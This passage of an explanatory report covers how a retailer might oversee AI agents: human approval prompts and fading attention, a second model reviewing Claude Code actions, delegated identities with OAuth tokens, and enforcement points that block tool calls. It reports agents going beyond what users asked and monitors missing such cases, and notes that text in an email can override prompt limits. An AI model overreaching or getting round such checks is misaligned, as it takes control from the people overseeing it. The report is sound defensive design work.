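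The second person also needs evidence that doesn't come from the first. In accounts, this is the supplier's invoice. If the agent writes the request, explains it and chooses the supporting facts, the manager has only the agent's account to go on. The host should fetch the old price and the product page directly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar precaution. A second model checks the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead it to a bad decision.

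### How attention fades

The largest published figures on approval come from Claude Code, which in its manual mode asks the user before it runs commands or edits files. Anthropic first reported that users accept 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so neither figure measures carelessness. Users' settings are more informative. At some point, 62% of users have turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

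Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The second-model check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

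Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and a developer might look harder at a command that could wipe her own files. Some of the decline may have come from testers who clicked through everything and so reached their fiftieth prompt sooner. But the detection rate would have to be several times higher in real work to reach the retailer's 70%. At 13.6%, a £1.50 review pays for itself only when a mistake would cost more than about £1,100, compared with £214 at 70%.

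People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's agent, Claude Code, and its programming interface. The news site The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% to 9% of turns. Experienced users seem to replace some step-by-step approval with watching the agent and intervening. The figures don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments, and people who keep using an agent for 750 sessions may have trusted it more from the start.

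### More prompts or fewer?

Those who want fewer prompts argue that unnecessary ones teach people to click without reading. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites responses to a US government consultation in which Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core weakness, and Microsoft argued for escalating only uncertain or higher-impact actions. It also cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down. Such attacks are harder when the host limits how many requests an agent can submit and holds the rest.

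The argument for more prompts is that people can't refuse an action they never see. Any rule that decides which requests a person sees will leave out some that they should have stopped. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) also found that people don't necessarily pay more attention when they get fewer prompts. In its experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling.

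One group reviewed every action. For a second group, a model let eight actions through and sent the other ten to the group for review, including all seven excessive ones. Although this sorting was ideal, the second group approved 46% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the first group. A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, saw about 11 prompts each, and approved 67% of the excessive actions that reached them.

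The simulated day needed only about two minutes of decisions, too little to cause much fatigue, so it can't show how people treat the four-hundredth prompt. Nearly everyone approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, so "excessive" did not always mean unwanted. The third group's result is also hard to interpret, because each person's rules determined which prompts that person saw. Still, the second group's result suggests that companies shouldn't expect better decisions simply from cutting the number of prompts. Cutting prompts helps only if reviewers spend the time they save on the requests that remain.

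### Designs for approval

Approving one action at a time is only one way for a person to keep some control.

| Design | What the person decides | Main weakness | Possible use at the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Whether one exact tool call runs | Attention fades, and the reviewer may not see how steps combine | Promises of money; large price cuts |
| Approval of a bounded batch | Whether a fixed list of calls runs | One bad item is easy to miss in a long list | Sixty new prices from one supplier |
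| Approval of a plan | The goal and the main steps | The agent may depart from the plan | Finding and correcting mismatched prices |
| Monitoring with power to interrupt | Whether to stop work in progress | Someone must be watching, and the work must be slow enough to stop | An approved email going to 10,000 customers in stages |
| Review by a second model | Only what the model passes on | The models may make the same mistakes | Routine replies about parcels |

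Approving changes in a batch saves time because the manager can sort them. She might look closely at the five largest changes in a supplier's price list, glance at the rest and approve all sixty together. The host must then run exactly those sixty changes. The best batch size depends partly on how much work a mistake would spoil. If each step has a 2% chance of going wrong, a run of 30 steps has a 45% chance of at least one error, and a run of ten has an 18% chance.

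Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that schedules checks to minimise the expected total time spent checking, finding and correcting errors, and redoing work. In an experiment with 48 people, tasks took 13.54% less time with these intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the intermediate checks. This is useful evidence for work that people can redo, but the retailer can't use it to decide how often to check irreversible actions, because the model includes lost time but not lost data.

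People seem to engage more with plans than with single commands. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits but only 3% of individual permission requests. However, a developer may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach, so the 39% doesn't show that people find dangers in plans. A plan also has to remain in force while the agent works. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends organising the display around the user's expectations of how the agent should do the task, and consulting the user when those expectations change instead of at every action. For example, if the manager has approved corrections to one supplier's products, the host should consult her before the agent changes the price of another supplier's products.

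A person can't interrupt an action that finishes before they can react. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore lists interruption alongside a preference for reversible forms of action, such as drafts, dry runs and recycle bins, which let the person stop an action before it becomes final.

A second model doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's experiment it blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that the model allowed. Adding a tester's judgment to the model's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped by less than one percentage point. But the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the model still let through 11% of them. In an earlier test, the check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that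 Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves.

### Four hundred requests a day

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes the oversight of many agents as a problem of allocating scarce human attention. If the retailer's agent submits 400 requests a day and one reviewer spends 20 seconds on each, the reviews take about 2.2 hours of her day. The volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues spent about 20 seconds per request when they saw a short description or the exact arguments, and they approved roughly half of the unsafe requests. With a full log, they needed 38.6 seconds per request, and at that pace 400 requests would take 4.3 hours.

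The £1.50 review in the earlier calculation is a different kind of job. At £20 an hour, £1.50 pays for four and a half minutes of a reviewer's time, and 400 such reviews would take 30 hours.

Now suppose that the host sends only the riskiest 5%, or 20 requests, for review. In the comparison below, 1% of all requests are wrong, which makes four a day, and the riskiest 5% contain two of them. A quick look catches 14% of errors, about the rate among Anthropic's testers, and a careful one catches 70% (all of these figures are illustrative):

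| Review | Requests | Time for each | Total time | Errors the reviewer sees | Errors she catches per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, quickly | 400 | 20 seconds | 2.2 hours | 4 | 0.6 |
| Riskiest 5%, quickly | 20 | 20 seconds | 7 minutes | 2 | 0.3 |
| Riskiest 5%, carefully | 20 | 4.5 minutes | 1.5 hours | 2 | 1.4 |

If the retailer only cuts the number of prompts, it saves two hours but catches half as many errors. If it uses most of the saved time to review the remaining 20 requests more carefully, it catches more than twice as many errors as before the cut. Careful review of the riskiest 5% matches a quick look at everything only if that 5% contains at least a fifth of all errors, so the ranking must be at least four times better than picking requests at random. Ranking by possible loss also directs the reviewer to the expensive errors.

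The other 380 requests now run without a person deciding on them. The pricing manager or the head of customer service has to grant that permission knowingly, with limits, and accept that about two wrong actions a day will go through unseen. Checking a small random sample of these requests would show whether the ranking is missing something, but only slowly. A sample of five a day would include an error about once every 38 days.

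The reviewer also encounters an error in one request out of ten instead of one in a hundred, so she has more reason to keep looking. The retailer can raise that share further by planting mistakes, but it may have to do so often. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent's first attempt at the previous task had visibly failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a reminder to be careful wears off very quickly.

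## Under whose identity should an agent act?

Suppose a customer service adviser asks the retailer's agent to answer a customer whose parcel is late. The email system could record the sender as the adviser, an account that several programs share, the agent's own account, or the agent acting for the adviser. The choice also affects what the agent can do, because most systems decide what to allow by checking the rights of whoever makes the request.

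### Four arrangements

In this example, the adviser can read orders, email customers and issue refunds. The agent's account can read orders, email customers and submit price changes for approval.

| Arrangement | What the agent can do | What the log shows | Where it is defensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser's own credentials | Everything she can do, including refunds | Only the adviser | An old system that accepts only staff logins, while she watches |
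| A shared service account | Everything that any program using the account needs | Only the account | Reading data that is neither personal nor secret |
| The agent's own account | Whatever the retailer has allowed the agent | The agent, but not who asked | Scheduled work with no employee present |
| Delegation | Only what the adviser, the agent and the task all allow | The adviser and the agent | Work that an employee asks for |

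An agent that uses the adviser's credentials is impersonating her. The standard definitions of impersonation and delegation come from *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones et al., 2020), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. In impersonation, the agent has the adviser's rights within some context and is "indistinguishable" from her there. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the target system can see that it is acting for her.

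*Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an unfinished draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, adds two practical tests. The adviser must be able to withdraw the agent's permission without losing her own, and the record must show which actions were the agent's. The report gives the example of a nightclub that admits people who know a personal code. If you tell a friend your code, you can't shut her out without changing it for yourself, and the club can't tell which of you came in.

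An agent can impersonate the adviser without getting all her rights. RFC 8693 allows an impersonation token that covers a few actions, lasts a short time or works only once, which is much safer than giving the agent her password. But if the agent sends a customer someone else's address, the adviser still appears in the log as the sender.

With a shared service account, nobody gets the blame unfairly, but only because the log doesn't identify anyone. The account also tends to gain rights over time. If a stock program needs to update the warehouse and a reporting program needs to read sales, an agent that shares their account can do both.

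### How common are borrowed identities?

Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, a survey report for the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, gives the shares of organisations that use each kind of identity when an agent acts:

| Identity the agent uses | Organisations |
|---|---|
| An application or workload identity, which belongs to a program | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
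| The agent's own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many organisations use several arrangements. According to the survey's press release, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 228 IT and security professionals responded online in January 2026. Aembit paid for the survey and helped write the questions. It sells software for managing agents' identities, so it benefits if companies worry about those identities.

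The survey suggests that shared accounts and borrowed staff identities are both common. It doesn't support Baron's conclusion that most agents borrow an identity, because its figures count organisations, not agents. A company with one agent on a shared account and fifty with their own identities would count in both rows. A workload identity may also belong to one agent alone, so it isn't necessarily borrowed.

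The 68% in the press release's headline also needs careful reading. It covers everyone except the 32% of respondents who said they could distinguish agents' actions from people's "very clearly", so it may include people who can usually tell them apart. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever started it, though only 25% agreed strongly. Most respondents (74%) also agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. Borrowed accounts are a likely cause, because an agent inherits all the rights of the account it uses.

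### Scheduled work and old systems

The retailer's agent might compare the shop's prices with the price table at two o'clock every morning, when no employee is signed in. If the retailer stored the pricing manager's password for this job, the log would attribute the agent's actions to her, and the job would fail whenever she changed her password. The agent should therefore use its own account. The pricing manager is still the principal, because the agent draws on her authority. The retailer therefore has to record separately that she approved the schedule and set its limits.

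An agent may need to continue an employee's work after she has gone home. For example, an adviser may ask the agent to reply to a customer once the courier has answered, which could take until the next day. RFC 8693 allows for this with a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that a program can use to get new short-lived tokens while the user is away. A refresh token suits a delay of a day better than one of several months, because the adviser might change jobs in that time.

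*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, considers an agent that sets up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits over days or weeks. The paper recommends giving such an agent a lasting identity of its own, separate from that of the person who started the work. It also warns that this identity becomes a valuable target, because a thief could use it in several systems for a long time. If a step needs special approval, such as a signing bonus above the usual limit, the agent can use a protocol called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication to send a request to the right manager's device, then do other work while it waits.

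Old systems may not recognise agents. Suppose the retailer's warehouse software accepts only a username and password. South suggests placing a gateway, a program that all requests pass through, between the agent and the old system. The gateway checks a modern token that names both the adviser and the agent, then signs in to the warehouse software with a password that the agent never has. The warehouse log shows only that login, but the gateway's log shows who made the request, and the retailer can match the two by time or request number.

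The login should belong to the agent alone if the old system allows it. If every login has to belong to a real employee, the retailer may have to let the agent use an employee's login for a while. That employee should know about it, and the gateway should block everything except the few actions the agent needs.

An agent that clicks through websites is harder to identify and control. It uses a browser where the employee is already signed in, and South notes that a website can hardly distinguish its clicks from hers. It also bypasses the controls that companies place on requests from programs. The retailer should therefore connect its agent directly to the email and pricing systems, even if browser access would be quicker to set up.

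### Delegation, step by step

For the reply about the late parcel, delegation works as follows:

1. The adviser signs in with her staff account and receives a token that names her.
2. She gives the agent the task. The authorization server, the software that issues permissions, records a grant that lets the agent answer routine questions for her, in cases assigned to her, until her shift ends. The retailer can approve such grants for all advisers in advance, so she doesn't have to click through a request each time.
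3. When the agent has written the email, the host sends the authorization server the adviser's token and a token that identifies the agent. It asks for a new token that the email system will accept. The server checks both tokens and the retailer's policy, then issues one that lasts five minutes.
4. The host sends the new token with the tool call. The email system checks it, sends the email and records both names.

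RFC 8693 covers the exchange in the third step. The host has to send the agent's token as well as the adviser's, because an exchange with only her token can only produce impersonation. Even when the server receives both tokens, the standard does not require the new token to name both the adviser and the agent. A retailer that believes it has set up delegation should check that an issued token names both.

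This is what the token for the email might contain (all values are illustrative):

```json
{
  "sub": "adviser-17@shop.example",
  "act": { "sub": "service-agent@shop.example" },
  "aud": "https://email.shop.example",
  "scope": "reply:case-58213",
  "exp": 1791381900
}
```

| Field | Meaning | What the email system should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| `sub`, the subject | The adviser for whom the agent is acting | A subject who has no right to email customers |
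| `act`, the actor | The agent making the request | An agent that the retailer has not approved |
| `aud`, the audience | The system that may accept the token | A token meant for the pricing system |
| `scope` | The permitted action and case | An email to any other customer |
| `exp`, the expiry | 14:05 Universal Time on 7 October 2026, in seconds since 1970 | Any request after that time |

A real token would normally also name the authorization server and carry that server's digital signature, so that the email system could detect changes to the token. The standard defines a place for the scope but not what "reply:case-58213" means, so the retailer has to decide that and build the email system to enforce it. The scope also does not restrict the contents of the email, so a separate check on the tool call has to catch a promise of money.

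An email system that ignores the actor field will still send the message, but it will record only the adviser. The agent will then be impersonating the adviser again, even though the retailer issued a correct token.

The host should keep the token away from the language model. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them, and Bucci and colleagues doubt that agents can keep secrets from someone who asks cleverly enough. The model only needs to write the email and name the tool, and the host can add the token afterwards.

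### Permission as an overlap

When the agent acts for the adviser, it should have only the rights that all three sources allow:

effective permission = adviser's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's scope,

where ∩ means the overlap. For the late parcel, this gives:

| Action | Adviser | Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read this customer's order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Email this customer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
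| Read another customer's order | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Refund £5 | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Submit a price change | No | Yes | No | Refused |

Considering only the adviser's rights would let the agent issue refunds, while considering only the agent's rights would let an adviser use the agent to submit price changes she has no right to request herself.

The task's scope prevents a different mistake, which security engineers call the confused deputy. Bucci and colleagues describe a program that runs with Bob's rights and writes its output to any file its caller chooses. Alice can't change Bob's log file herself, but she names it as the destination, and the program overwrites his billing records. The retailer's agent could make the same mistake if a customer gave it someone else's order number. The adviser and the agent can both read that order, so only the task's scope stops the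 agent from disclosing it.

RFC 8693 doesn't require this overlap. It suggests limits on scope and lifetime to reduce abuse, but the retailer's own policy has to calculate what the agent may do. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes a way to add this calculation to a company's existing permission rules. The proposed system checks the agent's identity together with the authority it has received, and applies both checks alongside the existing rules, so an agent can't gain access that those rules would refuse. The paper supports the design with formal proofs and speed tests on large artificial sets of permissions, but a company's real permissions, with years of exceptions in them, would be a harder test.

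They also criticise tokens for being fixed once a server has issued them. An agent decides what to do as it works, so a list of permitted actions drawn up at the start may be too short. It is better for the host to ask for a new token when the agent needs one than to start with a very long list. For example, the agent may find that the customer's complaint is about a wrong price, and the adviser can't authorise the correction. The host should then send the request to the pricing manager, and the new token should name her as the subject.

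The overlap can also include the rights of the people who will read the answer. In South's example, a finance director lets an agent answer questions in a chat channel. The agent can read salaries because she can, so it may reveal them to colleagues who can't. To prevent this, the agent would have to use only the rights that everyone in the channel shares. South reports that no widely used protocol supports this.

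### When one agent hands work to another

The service agent might ask a second agent, which specialises in deliveries, to find the parcel. The delivery agent has to look up one tracking record. It doesn't need to read the customer's order history or send her an email. It can exchange the token that it receives from the service agent for one like this (again with illustrative values):

```json
{
  "sub": "adviser-17@shop.example",
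  "act": {
    "sub": "delivery-agent@shop.example",
    "act": { "sub": "service-agent@shop.example" }
  },
  "aud": "https://tracking.shop.example",
  "scope": "read:parcel-58213",
  "exp": 1791381780
}
```

The outer actor is the delivery agent, which is making the request. Nested inside it is the service agent that asked it to do so. The new token grants less authority than the service agent has and expires two minutes before the email token. Each further agent in the chain should receive no more authority, and no later expiry, than the agent before it.

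The IETF standard RFC 8693 lets an authorization server list earlier actors in the token and narrow the scope at each exchange, but requires neither. Any earlier actors it lists are "informational only", and the tracking system must not use them when it decides whether to allow the request. It may consider only the current actor and the main fields of the token, such as the subject and scope. If the retailer has stopped trusting the service agent, the authorization server has to refuse the exchange, because the tracking system may not refuse the request on that ground.

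Revoking one token doesn't automatically revoke the tokens obtained from it either. As Jones and colleagues explain, an exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. If the retailer revokes the service agent's token at 14:01, the delivery agent's token will still work until 14:03 unless the retailer has built a way to cancel it. Two minutes are unlikely to matter for a parcel lookup, but a token that lasted until the evening might.

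South argues that the system at the end of a chain should be able to verify the whole path back to the employee, which is more than RFC 8693 offers. This seems right when a request passes through companies that don't trust each other, since any of them might invent an earlier step. But inside one retailer, a single authorization server handles every exchange and can keep its own record of the chain.

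For fast agents, South also suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a token. An agent that sends one email a second could send 300 in five minutes. A single-use token would stop it after the first email, even if the retailer was slow to notice.

### Should a request prove its own authorization?

Delegation as described here still starts from identity. The adviser and the agent both have accounts, and the authorization server looks up what they may do. Bucci and colleagues would have the target system require proof that someone authorised the request, rather than identify who is making it, much as a cinema usher checks a ticket without asking for a name.

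They argue that a company often learns little from an agent's identity. Some agents exist for only a few seconds, so creating an account for each in every system is impractical. Nor can anyone hold an agent responsible for harm. They compare this to a car accident, after which you care much more about who was driving the other car than about its identification number. For an agent, the closest equivalent to the driver is the person who gave it the task or the company that supplied it.

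Another argument is that people who can't share access properly find workarounds. If Bob may read a file but only Alice can add Carol to the list of readers, Bob will probably give Carol his password when Alice is away. The log then attributes Carol's access to Bob. A proof that Bob could narrow and pass to Carol would let her read the file under her own part of the chain. Bucci and colleagues likewise think it is a mistake to forbid people or agents to delegate further, because people and agents will find a way around the ban and the record will be worse.

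Two existing token formats, Macaroons and Biscuits, let whoever holds a token make a more limited copy without contacting the server that issued the original. If the delivery agent received a token limited to one parcel, the tracking system could check it without any information about the agent.

But a copy made without the server is hard to cancel. South calls revocation in such systems largely unsolved, because cancelling the first agent's access doesn't immediately cancel the copies other agents hold. Proofs also depend on secrets, and Bucci and colleagues admit that an agent might reveal them. Their draft mentions a proposal for ordinary software to hold the secrets and use them for the agent, which closely resembles the host's role in the email example. Old systems are also an obstacle, since most are designed around accounts.

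The argument overstates the difference between the two approaches. The token for the late parcel already carries its scope, audience and expiry, so the email system doesn't have to look up the agent's full list of rights. And a proof that can't be traced to anyone in particular wouldn't help the retailer if something went wrong. Even Bucci and colleagues say that each person who delegates must be able to identify whom to hold responsible.

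For work within the retailer, the authorization server should stay in control, because it can refuse the next exchange as soon as someone reports a problem. Proofs make more sense when a courier's agent needs to read one delivery address. The courier may use thousands of short-lived agents, and the retailer has no reason to create accounts for them. The retailer could instead give the courier a proof that covers one address for one day, and hold the courier responsible for how its agents use it.

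### Knowing which agents exist

The retailer can't withdraw an agent's access if nobody remembers that the agent exists. In April, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reported results from another survey, commissioned by Token Security, which sells security software for agents. It found that 82% of organisations had unknown agents running in their systems and only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. Strata, which commissioned a third survey from the alliance, reports that 23% of organisations had a formal, company-wide strategy for managing agents' identities. The sponsors all have something to sell, so these percentages are more useful as a reason to check one's own systems than as estimates for companies in general.

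An inventory needs to list each agent's purpose, owner, model and version, the systems it can reach, the credentials it uses and how to switch it off. The head of customer service could own the entry for the retailer's agent, while the pricing manager still owns the permission to change prices. The owner should be a named person with a deputy. Baron found that responsibility for agents' access lay mainly with security teams in 28% of organisations, developers in 21%, IT in 19% and identity specialists in 9%, while another 9% had no clear owner. Any of these teams can manage access, but each may assume that another is doing it.

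Bucci and colleagues ask whether copies of a very short-lived agent share one identity or have one each. The retailer might, for example, start a new copy of its agent every hour and run each copy for a few seconds. It could list the agent once in its inventory and give each run its own number in the log. The head of customer service would then have one entry to maintain, and an investigator could still find the run that went wrong.

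Replacing credentials regularly, which security teams call rotation, limits how long a thief can use a stolen one. If the retailer replaces a password every 30 days, someone who steals it at a random moment can use it for 15 days on average. For a five-minute token, the average is two and a half minutes. In Baron's survey, 20% of organisations replaced agents' credentials continuously or at each use, and 17% did so daily or weekly. Another 21% replaced them monthly or less often, and 9% rarely or never. The remaining 33% didn't know.

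Short-lived tokens are little help if a thief steals the long-lasting key that the host uses to obtain them. A framework called SPIFFE replaces that key with short-lived identity documents that the company's own infrastructure issues and renews automatically. It works well on machines the company controls, but South notes that it doesn't extend easily to machines another organisation controls.

Revoking a credential also differs from removing an agent. If an adviser leaves, the retailer should cancel every grant in her name, including any refresh tokens, while the agent continues to work for her colleagues. If an attacker takes over the agent, the retailer has to cancel all its grants, disable its account, change the warehouse login behind the gateway, and delete the agent from each system's list of permitted users. South warns that an agent that stays registered after its tokens are revoked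 is still a dormant threat. The SCIM standard, which many companies use to create and delete staff accounts automatically, can send the deletion, and another standard, the Shared Signals Framework, can warn other systems.

Only 29% of Baron's respondents were very confident that they could quickly revoke a misbehaving agent's access. The retailer could test how quickly its own revocation works by revoking the agent's access on a quiet morning, having the host try to send a harmless email every ten seconds, and timing how long the email system keeps accepting the emails.

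### Where the standards stand

RFC 8693 became a standard in January 2020, before companies used language-model agents in this way. Most of the work written specifically for agents still consists of questions and proposals.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposes a project to show how existing standards, including OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM, could work for agents inside companies. The project excludes agents from untrusted outside sources for now. The paper sets no requirements, but asks readers how to handle delegation, how to link an agent's identity to a person's approval, and how to give an agent minimal rights when nobody can fully predict what it will need.

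The comment period ended on 2 April. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a talk due on 10 November, Galluzzo (2026) says NIST received more than 600 formal responses and is planning a project to demonstrate identification, authentication and authorization for agents. The project would eventually produce a voluntary practice guide with worked examples.

The OpenID Foundation's paper surveys the field rather than setting a standard. South concludes that existing methods work well when an employee is present and the agent uses several tools inside one organisation, but fall short when agents work across companies, continue without the user or act for several people at once. Most of the retailer's work is of the first kind, so it has little reason to wait for new standards before it stops using shared accounts.

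Several people at the IETF have proposed ways to fill the gaps in RFC 8693. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to name actors and state their types across different kinds of token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard has no common rules for preserving and checking a chain of actors through successive exchanges. It proposes six versions of such rules, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose.

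Both are Internet-Drafts. Individuals can submit these without IETF endorsement, and they lapse after about six months unless renewed. McGuinness's draft is due to expire on 1 November 2026 and the one by Prasad and colleagues on 17 December. The retailer can build the email example with the fields that RFC 8693 already defines. If it also wants to try the new ways of recording a chain, it should confine them to the authorization server and the gateway, so that it has to update only those two programs when a draft changes.

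## How are an agent's limits enforced when it acts?

The retailer can enforce a 20% limit on price cuts with a separate program that compares the old and new prices and blocks any larger cut, whatever the model writes. Telling the agent to stay within the limit is less reliable. The model usually follows such an instruction, but its input also includes the customer's email and the results of earlier tool calls. It may misinterpret the instruction, fail to apply it during a long task, or follow something in the email that contradicts it.

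An enforcement point is software outside the model that allows or blocks each tool call. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of AI tools for security testing, compares the probability that a forbidden call runs when an enforcement point checks every call and when the limit exists only in the prompt. With an enforcement point, the probability is zero if the check has no mistakes and the agent cannot bypass it. This holds even if an attacker controls the model, because the model can only propose calls. With a limit only in the prompt, the probability is at least as high as the probability that the model writes a forbidden call, and an attacker can raise it.

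*NOMOS* (2026) measured how often an agent breaks written rules without such a check. The agent, which ran on a fairly small model, handled simulated airline bookings. 66.3% of its calls that would have changed something broke the airline's policy, or 36.8% under a more lenient reading of the rule on customer confirmation. A stronger model would probably do better, but if the retailer's agent submitted 400 price changes a day, even a 1% failure rate would mean four daily violations.

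Surapani and colleagues accept that training a model to rank its instructions by source makes forbidden calls rarer, so the enforcement point has fewer to catch. But nobody can verify that such training works for every possible input, and the training produces no record of why a call went ahead.

### One price change, step by step

The correction of the kettle's price from £40 to £35 would pass through an enforcement point like this:

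| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Proposed call | The model writes a request to set the kettle's price to £35. The price is still £40. |
| 2. Identity and grant | The enforcement point checks that the request comes from the retailer's agent, and that the pricing manager's grant covers this kettle and is still valid. |
| 3. Arguments | It checks that the request names one existing product and a plausible amount in pounds, and reads the current price from the price table. |
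| 4. Policy | It calculates that the cut is 12.5% and finds the rule for cuts of that size. |
| 5. Decision | The rule requires approval, so it holds the call until the pricing manager approves a change from £40 to £35. |
| 6. Execution | It checks that the grant is still valid and the price is still £40, then sends the change to the pricing system. |
| 7. Record | It stores the call, the facts it used, the version of the rule, the decision, the manager's name and the pricing system's reply. |

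The enforcement point looks up the old price itself because the agent's figure may be wrong. If it relied on that figure, an agent that reported £36 would make the cut look like 3%. The software in *NOMOS* likewise uses only facts from real tool results and the user's messages, not the model's description of them.

The price is checked again just before execution because the manager may take an hour to answer, and a colleague may change the price in the meantime. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter version that the company ChainIT has designed for payments. The protocol calculates a short code, called a hash, from the payer, the payee, the amount and other details. Changing any of these details produces a different code, so the old approval no longer applies.

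Surapani and colleagues compare six places for an enforcement point. A check close to the model has access to the task and what the agent has read, but the agent may reach the target system by another route. A check at the target system catches every request but may receive only a valid credential and a number. The retailer should have both, because the host can trace the £35 to a customer's email, and the pricing system can block a request that never passed through the host.

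Neither check helps if the agent's database account can write to the price table, because the agent can then change prices without using the pricing tool. The retailer has to remove that write access before it can rely on any rule about prices.

### Roles, attributes and capability tokens

The most familiar way to express permissions is by role. Anyone with the role "service assistant" might be allowed to read orders, send emails and submit price changes. Roles are easy to manage but too coarse for deciding whether to allow a single call, because a role gives the same permission for every product at every hour.

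Rules based on attributes can be more precise. For example, they might allow a price change only if the product is not on promotion and the warehouse holds more than fifty units. However, someone has to supply these facts reliably. The warehouse system can supply the stock level, but perhaps only the agent can supply the purpose of the change. Surapani and colleagues note that the enforcement point must then either refuse too many actions or rely on the model it is supposed to control.

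A capability token permits its holder to do only one narrow thing, such as set a particular kettle's price to £35, once, within five minutes. "Capability" is an older computer security term for a permission, not for what an agent is technically able to do. A token for the whole email system would limit its holder no better than a broad role.

*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) applies this idea to an agent shutting down a server. The agent submits a proposal, and the system records the server's traffic, what depends on it and which policies apply. Several independent evaluators judge that record. If they approve, the system issues temporary authority for that action on that server, and may require a last check of the traffic. No agent therefore has standing permission to shut down servers. The design is conceptual, and using several evaluators would be excessive for low-risk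 actions.

Surapani and colleagues recommend combining the methods. The retailer could use a role to decide which tools the agent sees, attributes to judge each call, and a narrow token to carry out a change that the pricing manager has approved.

### A policy the pricing manager can read

Suppose the pricing manager decides that small cuts no longer need her approval. Her policy might look like this (all limits are illustrative):

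```text
PRICE CHANGES BY THE SERVICE AGENT
Owner: pricing manager

REFUSE  if the agent has no valid grant for this product
REFUSE  if the request changes more than one product
REFUSE  if the new price is more than 20% below the current price
ASK     if the new price is more than 5% below the current price
ASK     if the new price is above the current price
ALLOW   otherwise

If several rules apply, the strictest one decides.
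If a fact is missing, refuse.
```

A cut from £40 to £38 runs immediately, and a cut to £35 goes to her for approval. A cut to £30 exceeds the 20% limit, so the enforcement point blocks it even if she would have approved it, and she has to make the change herself if she wants that cut. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes the same three outcomes and also gives the strictest one precedence. In its design, a person's approval can satisfy a rule that requires review, but it can't extend the agent's authority.

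The policy still has a serious gap, because it looks at one cut at a time. If the agent keeps cutting the price by 5%, the price after *n* cuts is

price after *n* cuts = starting price × 0.95ⁿ.

After fourteen cuts, the £40 kettle costs about £19.50, or 49% of its starting price, although the enforcement point would have blocked a single cut to that price. This can happen without an attack. If the retailer and a competitor each tell their agent to undercut the other slightly, the two agents may keep lowering their prices all night.

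The pricing manager can close this gap by measuring cuts from the last price that a person set or approved:

```text
ASK     if the new price is more than 10% below the last price
        that a person set or approved
```

The first 5% cut leaves the price at 95% of that reference, and the second leaves it at 90.25%. A third would take it to about 86%, which exceeds the 10% limit, so the request goes to her. If the limit started afresh every Monday, the agent could make two cuts a week and bring the price down to 49% of the original reference after seven weeks.

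The agent could also cut every product in the shop by almost 10%. To prevent that, the manager needs a limit on the total:

```text
REFUSE  if the agent's cuts that no person has reviewed would
        together cost more than £500 a day at usual sales
```

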